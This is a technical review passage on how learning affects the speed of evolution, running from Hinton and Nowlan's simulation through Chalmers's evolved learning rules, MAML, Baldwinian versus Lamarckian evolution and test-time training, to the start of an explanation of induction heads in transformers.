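In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the condition implies that learning speeds selection until the final step, then slows it. Without learning, all incomplete genotypes are equally fit. With learning, fitness rises as correct alleles replace plastic ones, so the gain from learning rises too, which is how Paenke and colleagues explain why learning speeds up evolution here. At the final step, completing the genotype raises fitness from 1 to 20 without learning, but only from 19.96 to 20 with it. This may be why learning hurt the populations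 with few plastic alleles in the 2017 study, since they had a reasonable chance of producing the perfect genotype without learning, and learning removed most of that genotype's advantage.

In Daniel Papaj's 1994 model of insects, learning always slows evolution. An insect is born with a tendency x, between 0 and 1, to respond correctly to a new host plant, and each trial closes part of the remaining gap. Paenke and colleagues prove that the gain from learning in this model always falls as x rises. With the learning rate and lifetime in their example, learning reduces the gap, averaged over an insect's life, to about a sixth of its size at birth. An insect with x = 0.75 is 2.1 times as fit as one with x = 0.25 if neither learns, but only 1.4% fitter if both do.

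Learning can also speed evolution early and slow it later. Paenke and colleagues simulated a population climbing an S-shaped fitness curve, in which stronger genotypes learned more. The learners' genetic lead over non-learners grew until about generation 159 and then shrank.

In fruit flies, learning sped up selection for one preference and slowed it for another. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange, and bred each new generation only from eggs on one of the fruits. Before laying those eggs, flies in some lines could learn to avoid the other fruit from a bitter chemical added to it. After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the flies' innate preference, without the chemical. When they selected for pineapple, the preference for it rose from 42% to 55% with learning and to 48% without. When they selected for orange, it rose from 58% to 66% with learning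 and to 72% without. Paenke and colleagues suggest that the gain from learning rises towards intermediate preferences and falls beyond them, but note that other explanations are possible.

The condition predicts the average change over one generation, but only approximately predicts the change over many. It requires fitness to rise steadily across the range of genotypes in the population, so it cannot predict how long a population takes to cross a fitness valley. The proof also assumes that organisms reproduce in proportion to fitness, which they did not in Mayley's experiment.

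The speed of evolution also depends on when in a lifetime learning happens. Paenke and colleagues show that if performance counts throughout life and all genotypes have learning curves of the same shape, learning changes the speed of evolution in the same direction as when only the final result counts, but by less. The effect is weakest when most of the improvement comes late. If strong genotypes learn early and weak ones late, that difference alone can speed up evolution.

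### What this predicts about the pace of the outer loop

*Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect* (Ancel, 2000) disputes the general claim that plasticity speeds up evolution. The models behind the claim give high fitness to a single best phenotype and treat all the others as equal. In these models, learning creates fitness differences where there were none, so the condition predicts a speed-up. Using two kinds of model, Ancel found that the result depends heavily on the fitness function and the starting population. According to the review *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*, plasticity slowed evolution in most of these simulations. Ancel also found that a speed-up need not come with higher fitness, so a speed-up alone is not enough to explain why plasticity evolved.

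Learning can still help a great deal when the task is complex. In *Facilitation of Evolution by Plasticity Scales with Phenotypic Complexity*, simulated organisms evolved a series of functional systems over 25,000 generations. At a fairly low mutation rate, populations that could learn evolved many more systems than populations that could not.

Learning can also change which genotype evolves. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017) simulated foragers whose two foods varied in supply with the seasons. Foragers that could not learn evolved to specialise in one food, while learners evolved an intermediate aptitude from which they could adapt to either. A condition for how quickly evolution approaches a fixed goal does not cover this case.

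Where the goal is fixed and learning is effective and carries little fitness penalty, the condition predicts a fast learning stage followed by a slow assimilation stage. The formula behind the table gives rough estimates of both speeds in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. A genotype with ten plastic alleles and no wrong ones is 7.9 times as fit as one that cannot learn, so it would grow from 1% to 99% of an asexual population in about four generations. A perfect genotype competing with one that has a single plastic allele would need about 4,800. Recombination and drift change both numbers, but the runs showed a similar contrast. Wrong alleles vanished within a few dozen generations, while full assimilation, where it happened, took about 2,000. Morgan (2020) similarly concludes from the wider literature that plasticity can bring useful traits about sooner but slows their genetic fixation.

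Increasing the fitness penalty for learning, or varying how much learning each individual gets, should shorten the assimilation stage, because better genes then still raise fitness after everyone can learn. The condition does not predict when the learning stage begins. The gain is 1 for every genotype until one benefits from learning, and the length of this flat period depends on how soon mutation or recombination produces the first successful learner.

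## Simulations in which a learning rule evolves

Hinton and Nowlan built the guessing procedure into their simulation. In other simulations, the learning procedure itself has to evolve, which makes them a closer parallel to in-context learning. They also show that a population can do fairly well without learning and get stuck there, before it reaches the learning stage.

### A learning rule in 35 bits

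Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved rules for training very simple neural networks, in which a few inputs feed a single output through weighted connections. The genes contained nothing about a network's starting weights, which the program drew at random. They encoded only a formula for changing a weight after each training example. The formula could use four quantities: the current weight w, the activity a of the input, the network's output o, and the target t, which is the output the network should have given. The change in the weight was

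Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot).

Thirty bits of the genome set the coefficients k₁ to k₁₀, each of which could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. Five more set the overall scale k₀, which could be zero or a positive or negative value with a magnitude between 1/256 and 64. Every connection in a network used the same formula.

One possible setting is the delta rule, a standard method that engineers already used. It changes a weight in proportion to the error times the input:

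Δw = r · a(t − o),

where r is the learning rate. If the output should be 1 but is 0.3, the weight from each fully active input rises by 0.7r. If the output is right, nothing changes.

The tasks were yes-or-no questions about patterns of two to seven inputs, such as whether the fifth input is on. Chalmers chose only questions that a network of this kind can answer. To score a rule, the program took 20 tasks and did the following for each:

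1. It created a network with random weights between −1 and 1.
2. It went through the task's examples ten times, applying the rule after every example.
3. It tested the network on the same examples. A score of 50% was chance and 100% was perfect.

A rule's fitness was its average score. Each population had 40 rules and evolved for 1,000 generations by crossover and mutation. The best rule always survived into the next generation.

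At the start, every rule scored between 40% and 60%, so none produced much learning. The best rules at the end of ten runs scored between 79% and 98%, averaging 92%. Two of the ten were the delta rule, and two more were close variants of it. One of the two delta rules scored only 90% because its learning rate was low. Over a larger number of runs, Chalmers estimated that the delta rule appeared about 20% of the time.

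That is much more often than chance would produce. About one genome in 1.5 million encodes the delta rule exactly, and a run tests at most about 40,000 genomes, so random sampling would find it in fewer than 3% of runs. Selection must have been rewarding rules that were partly right. The ten winning formulas support this, because in every one the term for input times target raises the weight and the term for input times output lowers it, as in the delta rule. The six rules less similar to the delta rule add other terms or give these two terms unequal strengths.

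Chalmers made sure that the genome could express the delta rule, and acknowledged that this used prior knowledge about learning. Evolving a more complicated method, such as backpropagation, would require either a much larger genome or one designed with that method in mind. The experiment therefore shows that selection can find a good learning rule in a space known to contain one.

The learning ability rose early and without a long plateau. Chalmers reports that the fitness of the best rule climbed rapidly within a few generations, as selection acted on small differences between rules that were all near chance. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, an organism with one wrong allele gained nothing from learning. Chalmers's published curve is an average over ten runs, with one point every 25 generations. Changing a single bit can add a term to the formula or reverse its sign, so the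 best score in a single run probably rose in steps. If those steps came at different times, the average would smooth them out.

### How many tasks it takes to evolve a general rule

Chalmers then tested whether the evolved rules worked on tasks not used to evolve them. Rules evolved on 20 tasks averaged 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on ten new ones. Rules evolved on a single task averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones, barely above chance.

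A learning rule can be specific to one task even though it contains no weights. This could happen in one of Chalmers's tasks, where the network had to recognise one pattern out of twelve, so the right answer was "no" for the other eleven. A rule that lowers the weight of every active input, whatever the target, soon produces a network that always answers "no" and scores about 92%. On another task, where the answer is "yes" for eight patterns out of twelve, the same rule would score about 33%. The network's weights change a great deal during its lifetime, but the information about the task comes from the genes. Chalmers therefore describes such a rule as a developmental process for an innate ability, not as learning.

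Rules evolved on one to nine tasks did better than chance on new tasks but clearly worse than on the tasks they evolved on. With about ten tasks, the difference almost disappeared. Performance on the tasks used in evolution stayed near 90% however many there were, so no one could have told from that score alone which populations had evolved a general learning rule.

This change occurred across levels of task diversity, so it doesn't show how suddenly a general rule appeared within any run. Each point also averages ten runs, so an average of 70% on new tasks could mean ten moderately general rules, or five very good ones and five at chance. Transformers also need a minimum number of training tasks before they learn from context, though their minimum is far higher.

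Chalmers's genomes could not specify starting weights, so no network could inherit the solution to a task. Animals do have inborn behaviour, and learning has to improve on it.

### Learning in competition with instinct

Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller simulated this competition in the early 1990s. According to *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019), each agent lived underwater in one of two feeding patches and had to decide whether to eat the substances that floated past. Each substance was either food or poison, and either red or green. Agents got no feedback on their choices. Their networks could use Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. Evolution and Hebbian learning combined did better than either alone.

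Since the agents get no feedback, they need some other clue to connect a colour with food. Suppose that food has a distinctive smell, which agents are born liking, but that the smell correctly indicates food only part of the time. Suppose also that colour identifies food perfectly within a patch, but that the colour of food differs between patches, so genes cannot specify it. An agent can then learn which colour usually goes with the smell, and follow that colour from then on.

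The benefit of this depends on how reliable the smell is. The table below compares two agents that each meet 100 substances. The non-learner always follows the smell. The learner follows it for the first 11, notes which colour the smell pointed to more often, and goes by colour for the other 89.

| Smell is right | Correct choices without learning | Correct choices with learning | Proportional gain |
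|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 62% | 13% |
| 75% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Learning has no advantage at 50%, where the smell carries no information, or at 100%, where an agent that follows the smell makes no mistakes. Selection for learning is strongest in between, so a population should take longest to evolve learning when the smell is either almost useless or almost perfect. The calculation gives the strength of selection once a learner exists, which would affect how fast learners spread. It doesn't give the time until the first learner appears, so it can't show whether the average ability would rise steadily or after a plateau.

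The inborn liking for the smell competes with learning, because an agent that relies on it may do well enough without learning. But learning also depends on this liking, because the agent has no other way to find out what the colours mean.

In Le's own simulation, the teaching signal evolved. Agents searched for food using a network in which one part controlled movement and the other produced a target for it. During an agent's life, a standard learning algorithm adjusted the first part to match the output of the second, whose weights were fixed at birth. Agents received no external reward or correction, but selection favoured those that ate more, and therefore targets that led to food. After 100 generations, evolution with self-teaching had outperformed both evolution alone and self-teaching alone. Hinton and Nowlan had to assume that an organism could recognise success. In Le's simulation,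 a substitute for that ability evolves, although the learning algorithm is still supplied in advance.

### Why selection can get stuck before learning appears

Evolution is slow when learning brings only a weak benefit, but a worse problem arises when the first steps towards learning bring no benefit or do harm. Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, studied this problem in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. In the usual version of the task, a reward lies in one arm and changes sides during the agent's life, so the agent has to remember where it last found the reward and notice when the reward has moved.

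Suppose an agent makes 100 trips, and the reward changes sides halfway through. An agent that always turns left collects 50 rewards. One that returns to the arm where it last found the reward, and tries the other arm after a failure, collects at least 98. An intermediate agent might vary its choices without yet using the result, and it also collects about 50. If its less regular steering makes it hit a wall on one trip in ten, it collects about 45. Selection on the score would remove this agent, even though its descendants might have needed only one more change to become learners.

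A population that always turns left is then at a local optimum, where no small change improves its fitness, although a much better solution exists further away. Risi and colleagues argue that evolution tends to end up there because improving fitness without learning is easier at first. They expect the problem to be worst where learning would add only a little to fitness. For instance, if the reward changed sides after 90 trips, always turning left would already collect 90 rewards.

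Novelty search avoids the problem by ignoring the score and favouring agents whose behaviour differs from what the search has already found. An agent that sometimes turns right is new in a population that always turns left, so it survives and reproduces. An agent that responds differently after a reward than after a failure is also new. Risi and colleagues varied how misleading the maze was and found that novelty search significantly outperformed selection on fitness. In a follow-up, *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) traced part of the advantage to intermediate behaviours that could lead to learning, which novelty search found but fitness-based search missed.

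The trap also occurs when agents must evolve communication or memory. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* (2014) adapted the T-maze in three ways, so that agents had to communicate, remember or learn. Selection on fitness often settled on simple behaviour that used none of these abilities, while novelty search often produced the intended one. *Born to Learn*, a review by Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017), also describes how exploration evolved before reward learning in such mazes and led reward learning to evolve earlier. This fits the example above, where varying choices is useless until something connects them to the reward.

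These experiments establish that the choice of search method affects whether learning evolves, but they are less informative about how suddenly it evolves. A population selected on its score should climb to the level of the best fixed behaviour, stay there, and then improve quickly if a learner appears by chance. Learning would then emerge abruptly, from a plateau well above the score of an agent that does nothing useful. Averaging over many runs would hide the jump, because populations would leave the plateau at different times, or never. With novelty search, exploration can spread while the score stays flat, so a later jump in the score may only be the last of several changes in behaviour.

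Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has no such trap, because all its unsuccessful organisms have the same low fitness, so the population can't settle on a fairly good fixed behaviour. Chalmers's populations avoided the trap when there were many tasks, because no fixed answer does well on all of them. With one task, they settled on rules that were good for that task and almost useless for others. Adding tasks therefore makes the alternatives to learning less rewarding, which is similar to what novelty search does, though selection still acts on the score.

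Novelty search is an engineering tool, not a model of natural selection, which has no general preference for unusual behaviour. The more relevant finding for an evolutionary explanation of learning is that selection on fitness can stall before learning evolves.

### Three nested loops

Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, used 14 tasks to evolve networks that could learn a task not used during evolution. In each trial, a network received two stimuli in succession, each either 0 or 1, and then had to output 0 or 1. There are 16 possible tasks of this form, one for each way of assigning answers to the four pairs of stimuli. Miconi withheld the task of detecting whether the two stimuli were the same, which was the hardest for the networks to acquire. Miconi also withheld the opposite task, detecting whether they were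 different, because a network could otherwise have evolved to do that one and merely learned to reverse its answers.

Even a network that has mastered a task must remember the first stimulus until the second arrives. Miconi therefore counts three loops:

| Loop | Duration | What changes | What the change is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | One trial | The activity of the neurons | Remembering the stimuli |
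| Task | 400 trials of one task, which make up a lifetime | The learned part of each connection | Finding out how to respond |
| Evolution | 1,000 generations | The inborn strength and plasticity of each connection | Becoming able to learn tasks |

The strength of a connection during life is W + ΠP, where W is its inborn strength, Π is its inborn plasticity, and P is the part that learning changes, which starts at zero in every lifetime. The learning rule is fixed. It occasionally disturbs the activity of neurons at random, keeps a fading record of which inputs were active at the time, and uses the error at the end of the trial to adjust P. A large error pushes the connections strongly away from the preceding disturbance, while a small error hardly changes them. Over many trials, disturbances that help tend to leave a lasting effect. Miconi therefore evolved a network in which a given rule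 works, whereas Chalmers evolved the form of the rule.

At generation 0, the networks had this rule and a plasticity of 0.5 on every connection, but they learned little of the withheld task in 400 trials. After 1,000 generations, they learned it successfully. In a typical run, individual plasticity values spread out to between 0 and 1.83 while their median fell slightly, to 0.47, so evolution had not simply made the networks more plastic.

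Much of what a network needed for the new task seems to have been inborn. Miconi tested whether neural activity showed if the two stimuli were the same. It did not do so reliably at generation 0, but it did after evolution, even though none of the tasks the networks evolved on had required that information. Learning during life then made the signal more stable around the time of the response. Given the ranges Miconi reports, learning could change a connection's strength by at most about 0.2, while inborn strengths reached 1.77. Learning the new task may therefore have consisted largely of connecting information already in the network to the right answer.

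Miconi repeated the experiment without the learned part of the connections. These networks could still have learned by carrying information about a task from trial to trial in the activity of their neurons. That would be closer to in-context learning, where the weights also stay fixed. But they failed on both the withheld task and the 14 tasks they evolved on. Miconi points out that they had to handle many tasks with only 70 neurons, and that other researchers had trained recurrent networks to learn through activity alone. The result shows that plasticity was necessary in this experiment, but it doesn't show that learning from context generally requires it.

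Performance on the withheld task increased over the generations, and Miconi mentions neither a plateau nor a jump. The published curve shows the median of six runs, tested every ten generations. A median hides jumps less than an average does. If all six runs had jumped from chance to mastery at different times, the median would have risen in two large steps, when the third and fourth runs succeeded. The median could still hide smaller jumps, or jumps in runs far from it.

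In Miconi's simulation, a lucky mutant also cannot fill the next generation with its own offspring, the way the first successful learner did in Hinton and Nowlan's. Each generation begins with a single parent, and the program makes 1,000 mutated copies of it. It then combines all the mutations into one small change to the parent, giving more weight to those that worked better. Any sudden improvement would have to come from small changes to the parent that had a large effect on how well it learned.

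## Evolving starting weights that learn quickly

Miconi's simulation used a specialised learning rule, but most neural networks learn by gradient descent. When the inner loop uses gradient descent, the outer loop can search for good starting weights by either gradient descent or selection, so researchers can compare the two directly.

### Training for performance after learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the gradient version, MAML. Each round of its outer loop has four steps:

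1. Draw several tasks at random from a family of related tasks.
2. For each task i, copy the starting weights θ and train the copy on a few examples. With a single gradient step, the copy's weights become θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the loss on the task and α is the learning rate.
3. Measure each copy's loss on new examples of its task.
4. Discard the copies, and move θ a little in the direction that lowers their total loss.

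The objective is to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

which is the total loss after learning. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks minimises Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ), the loss before learning.

These two goals can be far apart even for a network with a single weight. Suppose task A has loss θ²/2, so its ideal weight is 0, and task B has loss 9(θ − 10)²/2, so its ideal weight is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step closes 10% of the distance to the ideal weight on task A and 90% on task B, where the loss is steeper.

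| Starting weight | Total loss before learning | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 125 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 365 | 4.1 |

Pretraining would produce a starting weight of 9, and MAML would produce 1. Learning can make up for a bad start on B but not on A, so the best starting weight for learning is close to the one that suits A. Moving from 9 to 1 makes the network eight times worse before learning but eight times better afterward.

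Step 4 takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient. For each task, the chain rule gives (I − α∇²Lᵢ(θ))∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²Lᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. Leaving out the second derivatives would move the solution in the example from 1 to 5, but it made little difference in real networks. In one test, Finn and colleagues gave a network one example image from each of five new classes and had it classify further images. Accuracy was 48.7% with second derivatives and 48.1% without them, and the network calculations took about a third less time without them. Conventional pretraining followed by fine-tuning (further training on the new task) reached 28.9%, and guessing would give 20%. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, which would make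 the second derivatives close to zero.

In another of their experiments, each task was a sine wave with a random height between 0.1 and 5 and a random phase, and the network had to predict the wave's value at any point after seeing a few examples. A network trained with MAML could do this from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the other half correctly, so it had learned that the curves repeat. A network pretrained on the same waves fitted the few points it saw and failed elsewhere. MAML had trained the network to improve after a single gradient step, but it kept improving with more steps.

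### Selection in place of the outer gradient

A year later, Fernando and colleagues applied Baldwinian evolution to the same kinds of task and compared it with MAML, Lamarckian evolution and evolution without learning. The table describes the four methods. For the three kinds of evolution, it uses the scoring from their simulated-robot tasks.

| | MAML | Baldwinian evolution | Lamarckian evolution | Evolution without learning |
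|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start of a task | Shared starting weights | Inherited weights | Weights left over from the previous task | Inherited weights |
| Change during the task | One or a few gradient steps | Many gradient steps | Many gradient steps | None |
| What counts | Loss after learning | Reward over all tasks, including while learning | Reward over all tasks, including while learning | Reward over all tasks |
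| How starting weights improve | Gradient of the loss after learning | Choice of parents and random mutation | Learning, choice of parents and random mutation | Choice of parents and random mutation |
| Weights passed on | Starting weights | Starting weights | Trained weights | Starting weights |

The main difference between MAML and Baldwinian evolution is that MAML uses the score to calculate which way to move every weight, while evolution has to try out mutants and use the score to keep the better ones.

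Selection is slower but places fewer restrictions on the inner loop. MAML has to work backwards through every gradient step, which becomes impractical when there are many, and it can adjust only quantities with a usable gradient. With selection, Fernando and colleagues could evolve the learning rate and a table of muscle commands along with the starting weights. In *ES-MAML*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2019) kept MAML's objective but estimated its outer gradient from many randomly altered copies of the weights. They point out that the original MAML program had calculated the second derivatives incorrectly for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Their version avoids second derivatives and often adapted better with fewer trials. It also allows inner loops other than gradient descent, such as hill climbing, which tries small random changes and keeps only improvements.

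### What evolution made innate about sine waves

For the sine-wave task, Fernando and colleagues drew 25 new waves in each generation. Every network trained on 10 points from each wave for five gradient steps, and its fitness was its error on 10 other points. The outer loop was either a genetic algorithm with 100 networks or natural evolution strategies, which kept an average set of weights, sampled 25 networks around it and moved the average towards the more successful ones.

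Both came close to MAML's accuracy and adapted to a new wave faster than a pretrained network did. Every network in a generation trained on the same waves, so a generation used no more data than one MAML update. But it used far more computation, because the genetic algorithm trained 100 networks on each wave, while MAML trains one.

After 20,000 generations, one evolved network produced a sine wave before it had seen any data. Fernando and colleagues regard this as genetic accommodation, their term for what this report calls assimilation. But a sine wave is also the best guess for a network that never learns, because the average of all the possible waves is itself a sine wave, with an amplitude of about 1.6 and a mean squared error of about 3.0. A pretrained network should approach this average too. The evolved network's initial output is therefore weak evidence that evolution had prepared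 it to learn, and the speed at which it fitted new waves is better evidence.

### Running in two directions and at ten speeds

The other two tasks used a simulated cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged robot that learned to run by reinforcement learning. A lifetime consisted of ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, with a gradient step after every 40 time steps, or about 75 gradient steps per episode. Fitness was the total reward from all ten episodes, so learning slowly reduced fitness.

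In the direction task, the cheetah had to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. Baldwinian evolution did best, followed by evolution without learning. Lamarckian evolution came last by a wide margin because its cheetahs ran only backwards. In the speed task, the target speed rose by 0.2 from one episode to the next. Lamarckian evolution did best, followed by Baldwinian evolution and then evolution without learning. A cheetah that had just learned to run at one speed was almost ready for the next, but the Baldwinian cheetahs had to start again from their inherited weights.

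The learning rate could also evolve. On the direction task, it rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 under Baldwinian evolution but fell to 0.00001, the lowest value in the runs, under Lamarckian evolution. This makes sense given what carries over between episodes. A Baldwinian cheetah starts each episode without what it learned in the last one and has 30 seconds to find out which way to run, so it benefits from learning fast. A Lamarckian cheetah that is good at running backwards would carry anything it learned in a forward episode into the next backward one, so it may do better by hardly learning at all.

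The evidence for these differences is thin. On the direction task, Fernando and colleagues report only five evolutionary runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one without learning. The two Baldwinian runs used different setups. In one, genes could also switch learning off for individual weights, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, but this neither sped up learning nor improved the final result. The Lamarckian cheetahs also differed from the Baldwinian ones in two ways, because they passed their trained weights to their offspring and carried those weights from one episode to the next within their own lives. A version that reset the weights before each episode but still passed on the final ones would show which difference made them fail.

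Fernando and colleagues conclude that Baldwinian evolution is better when tasks are varied or change quickly, and Lamarckian evolution when they are similar. In Thomsen and Rasmussen's *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), each agent had a string of bits, and the more closely it matched the environment's string, the more successfully the agent gathered resources. Here, however, Lamarckian agents did best when the environment changed quickly, followed by Baldwinian agents and then agents that could not learn. The order was reversed when the environment changed slowly, because agents were penalized for learning and gained little from it.

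The similarity between consecutive tasks may matter more than how quickly the environment changes. What a parent has learned is useful to its offspring if their first task resembles the parent's last one. This can happen in an environment that changes quickly but keeps some continuity, but not when consecutive tasks require opposite behaviour. Where there is only one task, it may matter little whether offspring inherit trained weights. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) reports that Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance performed about equally well in networks that evolved to control simulated machines.

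### Why learning persists when tasks vary

The more important contribution of the 2018 experiments is the idea that selection cannot replace learning in tasks where no inborn behaviour is good enough. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the right network never changed, so an organism born with it had no need to learn. In the direction task, a cheetah that always runs the same way is wrong in half of its episodes, so fixing its behaviour at birth would lower its fitness.

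Whatever the tasks have in common can become innate. In the sine-wave task, all the waves have the same shape, so a network can start with a tendency to produce such curves, but it has to learn the height and phase of each new wave. For the cheetah, the coordination needed for running may be useful in both directions, but it has to learn from experience which direction to run. Fernando and colleagues describe this as the assimilation of learning biases. The outer loop makes some things easier to learn but does not replace learning. They suggest that this gives the Baldwin effect a second role, in addition to smoothing the fitness landscape for a problem with one solution.

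Learning persisted, as expected, because a population could not do well on these tasks without it. The rise in the learning rate is more informative, because selection could have improved only the starting weights.

It is harder to show that learning caused the inborn changes. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) evolved some layers of a network while others learned during its life, and they warn that this combination alone doesn't demonstrate a Baldwin effect. Showing one would take separate experiments that remove the suspected cause. The cheetah runs without learning partly do this, but a single run on the direction task is weak evidence.

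### Faster learning while performance stays flat

Fitness in these experiments depended on how well networks performed with learning. When Midler and Vazquez tested the evolved networks without learning, they found almost no improvement, even though the time the networks needed to learn had fallen by a factor of ten.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (eLife, August 2026), Midler and Vazquez used the Baldwinian scheme on one task at a time. In every generation, each network trained briefly by gradient descent, and the three that performed best afterward became the parents of the next generation.

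The first task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both produced networks that lasted all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, networks kept the pole up for 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 steps of untrained networks. Yet their behaviour had become more consistent. Given the same random positions of cart and pole, they pushed in the same direction as successful networks more often than chance would predict.

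In the second task, a network had to learn facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) before selection, and evolution continued for 4,000 generations. The networks' loss stayed flat or rose. Midler and Vazquez then took a network from every 250th generation and trained it until it was more than 99% accurate. This took 1,597 epochs on average without evolution, and the number fell steadily over the generations to 148.

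Evolution also changed the order of learning. A network that starts from small random weights usually learns to separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and individual species last. The evolved networks learned all these distinctions at about the same time.

Selection acted on performance after training, so the loss before training could stay flat even as the networks evolved to learn better. In the one-weight example above, the starting points that learn best perform worst before training. Midler and Vazquez seem to have plotted the loss before training, but one of eLife's reviewers wondered whether it was measured after the 100 epochs of training. If it was, the score that determined which networks reproduced was flat too, and it is hard to see how selection could have been improving anything.

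The editors called the study useful but the evidence "incomplete", and found it unclear how much the models differ from earlier ones. One reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of ES-MAML and similar to that of Fernando and colleagues. The reviewers asked for tests with several tasks and with different amounts of training per generation. Without those tests, it is hard to tell whether flat performance is typical or results from the particular settings, since either plenty of training or none would have produced networks that could do the task. eLife lists the paper as not revised, and the reviews appear without a reply from Midler and Vazquez.

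The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison without selection. One reviewer proposed repeatedly training a network briefly and adding random noise, to see how much of the gain came from selection. The published settings suggest that noise alone might produce much of it. Networks for the plant-and-animal task began with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 rounds of noise add up to a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63, roughly ten times the original spread.

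Larger random weights alone could make learning faster. When the weights are tiny, the hidden units respond almost identically to every plant and animal, and gradient descent needs many epochs to separate the responses. With larger weights, the responses differ from the start, which would explain why the evolved networks separated all the levels at once and why learning time fell so steadily. This also fits another reviewer's suggestion that evolution had only pushed all the items apart. A run with randomly chosen parents would test the idea.

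The numbers also provide little evidence of how repeatable the result is. The 148-epoch figure has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that Midler and Vazquez trained the same evolved network repeatedly. Independent evolutionary runs would probably have varied. The method also doesn't save computation on a single task, because evolution, with 100 networks per generation, used 40 million epochs to shorten training by about 1,450.

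### What a flat curve can hide

The same increase in learning ability can produce three different curves, depending on the test. Accuracy before training stays flat across generations. The number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy falls gradually. If a researcher trains every generation for 1,000 epochs and records only whether it reaches 99%, the result switches from failure to success when the number of epochs needed drops below 1,000. That jump would depend on the choice of 1,000 epochs, much as some jumps in performance with model size depend on the metric.

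Gradient descent as an outer loop can also improve learning ability without improving performance. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. On some tasks, including one that requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's score with four examples in the prompt did not change throughout pretraining, but further pretraining still helped when the checkpoints were fine-tuned on those tasks. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports a similar result for image networks, where fine-tuning on photographs or clip art gave better final results from later checkpoints, even after performance on the original task had stopped improving.

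A model's performance can also improve while it becomes worse at learning from further training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that OLMo-1B kept improving as its pretraining was extended from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the longer-trained version did up to 3% worse. Controlled experiments with smaller models suggested a cause: the longer a model had trained, the more a change of a given size to its weights damaged its existing abilities. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Neither a rising nor a flat performance curve is therefore enough to tell whether a model is getting better at learning.

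None of these models had an outer loop that rewarded performance after fine-tuning, so changes in how well they learned were a side effect. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) added one in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their language model stores the text it reads in some of its weights, which it updates by gradient descent as it reads. In a small test model with no attention mechanism, this helped only slightly if the starting weights came from ordinary training. When a MAML-style outer loop had trained them for performance after learning, the model did almost as well as one that could look back at the whole text. The method also works with three billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, although that version keeps attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the same kind of outer loop to prepare a language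 model to learn from several attempts at a problem before it writes a final solution.

These results belong to the starting-weights matching, where a lifetime is a run of gradient steps. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) connects it with the prompt matching by training a small language model so that a gradient step on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. But the flat curves are harder to apply to in-context learning. If Midler and Vazquez's curve plots results from before training, it leaves out the inner loop. The usual measure of in-context learning includes it, so a long flat period on that measure means that the model gains no additional benefit from what it has read. Parts of the mechanism could still be forming during that period, before they are useful together, but establishing this requires looking inside the network.

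## How induction heads form in transformers

Researchers have studied the formation of induction heads more closely than that of any other mechanism for in-context learning. The mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand, so researchers can ask which of its parts exist before in-context learning improves.

### A circuit of two attention heads

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to, then copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query.

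Suppose the text so far is A B C A B and the model has to predict the next token. An induction circuit does this in three steps:

1. **Recording.** In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that holds C now also carries a record that B came before it.
2. **Matching.** In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final B and compares it with these records. The best match is the position that holds C.
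3. **Copying.** The induction head copies C from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict C.

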